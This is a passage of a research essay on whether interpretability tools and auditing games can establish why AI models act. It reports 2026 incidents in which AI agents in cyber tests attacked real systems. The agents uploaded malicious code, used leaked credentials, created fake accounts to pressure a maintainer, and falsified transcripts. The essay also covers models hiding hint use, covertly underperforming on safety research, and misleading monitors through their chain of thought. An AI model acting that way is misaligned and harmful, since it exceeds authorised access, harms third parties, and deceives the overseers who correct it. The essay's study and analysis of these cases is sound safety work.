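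Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. This objection matters less for finding grounds, which don't have to be beliefs, than for claims about what the model believes. Deleting the formula already shows that the reward made a difference, and the edit suggests that the model represented the reward at that token. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

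### Tests on claims about the model's processing

Agreement with an independent method, as in the tool case, is the best evidence that a translation is correct. Šekrst and Geld observe that such checks are easiest to find for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims or strategic deception, which investigators most want to detect. Researchers have therefore begun building tests in which they know the truth about the model's processing.

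Denamganaï ran planted-hint tests on two models. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the written descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint. Other models that read the descriptions could recover little about the hint's influence.

The descriptions also did poorly on a simpler task. Denamganaï asked a judge model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included closely matched false ones. The score is zero if a description helps no more than one from a different conversation would, and 100% if the judge is always right. With the descriptions, the judge scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, compared with 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. With an activation oracle's answers, it scored 19% for Gemma, but the oracle was told only to describe the text, which isn't how researchers normally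 use one. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, so they seem to capture the general subject but lose the details.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report more encouraging results on another small model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its internal states in the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. Qwen3-8B could also judge when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. Such descriptions can therefore reveal information that a model fails to give when asked directly.

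Hints were again a weak point. Early in training, the descriptions stopped becoming more useful for telling whether a hint had misled the model. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method clearly helped, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe is some evidence against this, although it read different models. The activations may contain the information even if the verbalizer hasn't learned to report it.

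Bazzani and Mossing reduced the verbalizer's false claims about the text by rewarding accuracy for a short period at the end of training. Rewarding accuracy throughout training made the verbalizer vague instead. The judge that gave these rewards ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. Training a verbalizer this way could therefore make it more accurate about the text, and more convincing to readers, without improving its claims about the model's inner state, which matter most to an investigator.

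Šekrst and Geld propose testing those claims one at a time. An investigator would edit the clause about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, the investigator can steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the clause implies. In Clara's case, changing "wealthy family" to "poor family" should reduce her lead over Martin. If it didn't, the investigator would have reason to doubt that wealth was the ground.

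## Do investigators find the right answer when it is known in advance?

Suppose an investigator concludes that the model chose Clara because it took her to be from a wealthy family. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows the true answer. The same is true of almost every ordinary output, so a method could produce convincing explanations for years before anyone learned how often they were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers have used internal tools on such questions, for example whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so.

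To know the right answer in advance, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour or aim, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. The trained model is called a model organism, and the exercise is called an auditing game.

### A hidden aim to please reward models

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game. Their target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe its two stages of training. The first stage used documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing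 so.

The model's hidden aim was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The individual biases were symptoms of this aim, so noticing the chocolate was not enough to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the aim. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), successful teams inspected the features that a sparse autoencoder found active in the model.

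Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was also crucial. Outside evaluators rarely receive this data, so the game is better evidence of what a developer's own staff could find than of what an outsider could.

Another approach compares a model's output probabilities before and after the suspicious training. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that this comparison picked out tokens including "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which each matched a planted bias, and "AI", which pointed to what the biases had in common. But this requires a version of the model from before the training, which an outsider may not have either.

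### Automated investigators

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, so it is hard to tell from one success which tools helped. An automated investigator can start the same game from scratch hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such an agent, which could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden aim in 13% of runs and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

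Success depended on searching the training data and using interpretability tools, but the two methods may have overlapped. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, including the Oxford documents, and failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

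They designed their own test in May 2026 to avoid this. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, both on general data without the Oxford documents. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the target's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the autoencoder's descriptions of the target's activations, which identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

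The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Agents that could search all the training data assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there, so they did worse than agents that could search only the early data, which contained the Oxford documents.

The natural language autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford paper. Its success may therefore have come from its own memory as well as from reading the activation. That hardly matters in this game, where the aim is to find out what the model knows, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know what was in the activation when the model wrote a particular line.

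The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An investigator without the earlier research could easily have picked the later layer and found the biases without finding their cause.

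### Success rates by tool

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training.

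The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. It examined each target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
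| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue instead of a conversation, and prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words. None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Text completion was especially effective on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles how they learned it. It reached 86.6% on those with weaker training against confession.

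Internal tools helped most on the same models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. On models that had both learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either type added more than 2.1 percentage points.

Part of the problem was the investigator, and a better one might get more from the same tools. One target cheated at programming by writing code that produced the answers to known test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and never looked for the cheating. Steering for honesty made targets confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which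 black-box questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### When the model explains itself

If a model would reveal its hidden rule when asked, a tool that inspects its internals may appear to help even if it only prompts the investigator to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to separate the benefit of such tools from the benefit of questioning. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule accurately, some learned to cite a false one, and some received no training in explanation.

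An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

Acc is the best accuracy achievable with the information in brackets. *D* is the set of observed decisions, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. *X* is a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. The term *I* measures how much information *W* adds about *Y* beyond *D*, *V* and *X*. If it is zero, the tool can't help predict *Y*.

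The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Added to ten decisions | No explanation training | Accurate explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

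Relevance patching uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. It was the only internal method in the table that consistently helped. It helped more with identifying which facts the rule used than with predicting decisions, which also requires the exact thresholds. On models without explanation training, it raised the investigator's score by 16.8 percentage points for identifying facts and 4.7 for predicting decisions.

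Zhong and colleagues then examined what each method's scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained over half of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens was therefore detecting what the model represented about the car, most of which had no influence on the decision.

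### A model trained to hide its use of hints

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar planted a behaviour much closer to the failures of self-report described earlier. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

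They then took cross-layer transcoders trained on the original Gemma model and applied them to the new one. Training had presumably changed something wherever the transcoders failed to reproduce the new model's computation. The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that had never been active in the original model were active on every prompt tested.

The tools therefore showed that the model had changed and roughly where, but they couldn't identify the change as the use of hints. Training had also changed the format of the model's answers, and the part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth of the total.

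Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of change was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof of a concealment mechanism that works whatever the hint says. But changes in format could produce a high correlation on their own if they make up most of the difference. When the hints were removed, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points. This test gives much better evidence of what the model was doing, and it requires no internal access.

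### Are planted aims easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves unusually strong traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's. Across 33 model organisms, the difference revealed the purpose of the training even on unrelated text. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

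Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each behaviour appeared about equally often, since a stronger behaviour would be easier to find. The behaviours still varied widely in how readable they were.

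Planted behaviours were often harder to find when researchers had mixed them into the ordinary data of an earlier training stage. They were harder still to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's responses. The training methods that made a behaviour easy to find also varied with the behaviour, the tool and the type of model, so a high score on one set of planted behaviours is weak evidence of a high score on another.

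Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* by a gentler method, using pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so some of its poor results in *Pando* may come from damaged models. This is only a correlation, and it was found for the logit lens, so it doesn't explain the other tools' poor results.

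The more serious difference is what an investigator has to look for. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An investigator can succeed by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. With a natural behaviour, the cause is often visible in the prompt. When Gemma misread randomNum(max, min), a tool that reported the concepts "max" and "min" would have been accurate but almost useless, because both words were already in the prompt.

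This probably explains why the kinds of tools that help in auditing games gave the investigator no advantage on natural behaviours. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens, or using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the investigator, made no real difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

### Marking against a known answer

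The grader of an auditing game knows the right answer. In *AuditBench*, the investigator submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. A real investigator with ten guesses still has to work out which one to believe. The best tool's 58% success rate is therefore closer to the chance that the right answer is on the list than to the chance that the investigator has established it.

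Grading rules can also favour a type of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to give credit when an agent found the root cause through the model's internals. This may favour natural language autoencoders, which produce that kind of evidence, though the change seems reasonable because the old rubric undervalued such reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them.

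Most of these games also have something to find in every target, so they can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor read transcripts from an automated tester and classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

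Working alone, the automated tester identified only one saboteur. It nearly always caught the sabotage when summarizing individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined about 2,100 summaries into an overall report. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal. The result is encouraging for detecting obvious sabotage, but weak evidence that investigators could catch a model that hides its aims.

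### From a disposition to a single output

Most auditing games test whether investigators can find a model's general disposition, which is a different task from explaining one output. Suppose the model that tries to please reward models writes a recipe for chocolate brownies. An investigator who has won the auditing game knows that this model adds chocolate to recipes to get a higher score. That hidden aim would explain chocolate in an omelette much better than chocolate in the brownies. Any model would put chocolate in chocolate brownies, so the aim may have made no difference to this recipe.

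*Pando* comes closer to testing both tasks at once. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test cases. Someone who knows the rule can therefore explain nearly every decision, although few ordinary decisions depend on a rule that simple.

The model with the hidden hints shows how much the two tasks can differ. Its disposition is certain because Singhal and Kumar trained it in. Without hints, it would answer about 38 of every 100 questions correctly. If it answers 98 correctly with hints, at least 60 of those answers depended on the hint, but as many as 38 may not have. As in the nursing example, only rerunning a particular case can settle whether its answer depended on the hint.

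## What could investigators establish about the 2026 cyber incidents?

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to explain harmful actions by models that had generated their own explanations as they acted. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody had planted the behavior, so nobody already knew the answer.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a piece of secret information. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

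In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

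Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

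### Reading the model's reasoning

The transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, with chain of thought before each one. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that a check on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". Before the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on the outside world, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic found only three places, covering about 1% of all actions, where the model clearly recognised evidence as real. It described the evidence as part of the simulation before 72% of actions and ignored whether it was real before 27%.

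In five places, the model saw signs that its environment was real and wrote that its next step would work either way. These remarks might indicate indifference to whether the environment was real, but none came when the model was considering a harmful action.

A model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation and one that had talked itself into that belief could write much the same chain of thought, so reading alone could not show which had happened. The chain of thought can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions when it ran on the full transcript, but about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

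### Fresh copies and follow-up questions

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, and something in its context made it interpret the same evidence differently during the incident.

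However, the gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to read an ambiguous output as simulated.

The bias is easier to see in how the model's answers changed over time. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers included this possibility. The rate had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating, so a fair weighing of that evidence should have raised the rate.

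The rate then jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the earlier transcript with a summary to save space. This suggests that the answers depended on the context's wording as well as on what had happened.

Other changes had smaller effects. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

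Anthropic infers that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes the model had a stable belief to report. It might instead have confabulated a new estimate each time. The answers also varied with wording, and "What's going on?" often produced a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

### Editing the evidence

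If Mythos 5 uploaded the package because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to go ahead. Anthropic tested this by resampling from two points in the transcript, with edits that made the internet look more real or more fake. At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, the realistic edits made it much more likely to write that the target might be real, in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it kept acting outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of runs with either kind of edit.

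This is the best evidence against the model's own explanation, because its stated view changed a great deal while its behaviour did not. But a model told only that the target *might* be real could still think it was simulated, so the researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

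So whether the target was real affected what the model did, but only once the answer was unmistakable. One possible reading, which fits both results, is that the model would continue as long as it might be in a simulation. If so, that possibility was a ground of its action, but the confidence it expressed was not.

Another experiment tested whether the model kept going partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's turns separated the reminder from that next turn, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Momentum may not be a ground in the sense used here, since the model's earlier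 actions could influence it even if it never represented them as a consideration.

Resampling is also limited because the edited outputs could not reproduce the original environment perfectly. The model's earlier harmful actions remained in the transcript, so some of its behaviour in the reruns may have been a continuation of them.

### Evidence from the activations

Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder and the template lens, or T-lens, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not put into words. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word in a large body of text.

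The T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model had not written any such words in those sentences. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations contained a sign that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model explicitly called it simulated. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, one description mentioned a real one.

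The researchers also looked at 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), rationalisation came up repeatedly in the descriptions, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted if at least ten of its tokens had such a description in at least three of five attempts.

Anthropic concluded that these results only "weakly suggest" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The T-lens difference is small, the lens scores only single words, and the autoencoder can confabulate. The rationalisation signal, "building a justification for continuing", may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and it would probably have continued afterwards.

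The word "real" is ambiguous too. A "real" payment page could be one that exists outside the exercise, or one that loaded properly instead of returning an error. The 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder's output describes things as real in ordinary transcripts.

Both tools only read the activations, so even a reliable reading would not have shown that a doubt affected what the model did. Anthropic gave the readings some weight because they agreed with each other and with the results of the follow-up questions, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

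### Two other models

In both of the other incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, a model attacked a real organisation during an exercise. The incidents looked similar from outside, but the experiments suggest that the grounds for the attacks differed.

A model that Anthropic uses only internally lost its assigned target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model reached the internet. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system that it believed was another competitor's target, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

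This model seriously considered the question but misread the evidence. It classified 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy classified 66% of them that way. When the researchers later suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its conclusion about the internet.

The fact that it stopped seems to show concern for real companies. But when the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might still have stopped eventually. If each further set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within *n* sets would be:

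P(stop) = 1 − 0.945<sup>*n*</sup>

After 500 actions (*n* = 50), this would be about 94%. But if its decisions were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

Using the autoencoder, the researchers found a consistent rationalisation signal at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. They also found such signals in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop. This comparison makes the result a little stronger than the one for Mythos 5, but ten answers are not many, and Anthropic again rated the evidence as weak.

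Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the website and its users were real. In follow-up questioning, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always answered that it had none.

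| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | Much more doubt in its reasoning, no clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the host is real | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced with a fictitious one | Rate of backing off fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | Rate of backing off rose from 5.5% to 100% |
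| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is years old | Actions against the company stayed about the same (69% and 67%) |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | Fell from 69% to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Firm instruction that access is prohibited | Fell to 0% |

Opus 4.7's self-report is consistent with the experiments. The model wrote that the target was real but part of the exercise, and in the experiments its behaviour depended on authorisation and not on whether the target was real. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model acted on a belief that it had permission. The evidence for such a belief is weaker, because the model might have obeyed a notice forbidding access simply as an instruction, without ever having had a view about permission. In reruns of key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5%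 of the time.

Anthropic has assessed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, only in a preliminary way.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also attacked strangers in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

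The institute was at first more cautious than Anthropic had been. Its researchers wrote in August that they weren't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. UK AISI's was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary from a compaction just before the model submitted its code, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another model imitating its tools, or asked it about the situation.

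With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one explicit line stopped the original upload. The difference may be due to where the information appeared, since Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic also found, in an experiment with reminders, that even clear instructions quickly lost their effect.

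Five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested in this way also attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A question about harm can prompt a judgement that a model wasn't making during the task, so the models' answers don't establish that they recognised the harm during the task and carried on. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training to test this.

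They also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model did. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the year, 2026, although that was the correct year.

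Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability doesn't explain them, and every mistake favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. The first argument is strong, but the second is somewhat weaker. The maintainer really was a person, and a poor argument for a true conclusion is harder to notice, so the researchers may have been more likely to spot bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't a person.

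### Access from outside and inside

UK AISI had much better access than most outside investigators. Its researchers could read the full chain of thought of every model they analysed, rerun the models with safeguards switched off, and discuss unredacted transcripts with Anthropic. But their evidence still came mainly from the models' reasoning and answers, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either.

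When investigating its own incidents, Anthropic could also read activations, search training records, and test versions of a model from different stages of training. It found milder forms of biased reasoning during Mythos 5's training, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. In some flawed training tasks, the model had justified reckless actions by correctly pointing out that the website was simulated. Neither behaviour became more common as training went on. Full access let Anthropic test more explanations, but it could not identify a single root cause.

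On the main question, both organisations think that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and that its written belief that they were simulated does not adequately explain what it did.

### Why did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model might attack a third party while trying to solve a challenge. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason for this kind of improvement, which could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

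Anthropic had already presented evidence for better training in September. It had developed training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for stopping, but it didn't use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It later trained a version with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

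Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, and a model that recognises such a test may behave well only for that reason.

Investigators need to distinguish two kinds of suspicion, because they seem to have opposite effects. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more readily, since nobody would be hurt, while one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may hold back. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, each time after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

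The training experiment can't rule out UK AISI's explanation, because Anthropic also used simulations to measure the improvement, and the extra training might have made the model better at recognising them. The higher awareness of newer models doesn't prove that awareness made them behave well either. Investigators with the weights could test this by suppressing the relevant internal states, as Anthropic's researchers did in the blackmail scenario.

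*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an earlier test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, and in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When Anthropic steered it away from representations of being tested, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9% with some steering directions but stayed between 0 and 5% with most. Its predecessor's rate was about 11%. Awareness of being tested seems to account for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not all of it. The same experiment on Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would be more informative than further comparisons of their outputs.

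### Two cases at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. Henry recounts that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents left for one another. He searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

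METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could therefore rerun the model with one piece of evidence changed, which had been the most useful method in the Anthropic cases. The written record was also unreliable. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts.

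METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That may well be right, because many agents wrote about this motive and acted consistently with it. But the conclusion relies on text that the agents expected the scorer to read, and nobody could test it by telling the agents how the scoring worked and seeing whether they still attacked. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents.

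In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI could run as many controlled comparisons as it liked. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

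This comparison shows that the way the task was presented made a difference, much as deleting Clara's rowing line did. It doesn't show what the model took "safety research" to mean. The drop was associated with ethical doubts, for example about teaching models to evade monitors, but that doesn't show that the doubts caused the poor work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour.

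### How strong is the evidence in practice?

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is questionable, because relying on the chain of thought produced the mistake in July. Researchers can use their experience to notice when an answer is evasive, but not to determine whether it is true. Among results that depend on automatic grading, Anthropic says it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the resampling experiments. A badly calibrated grader will often make similar errors in both conditions, so the difference between them can still be informative.

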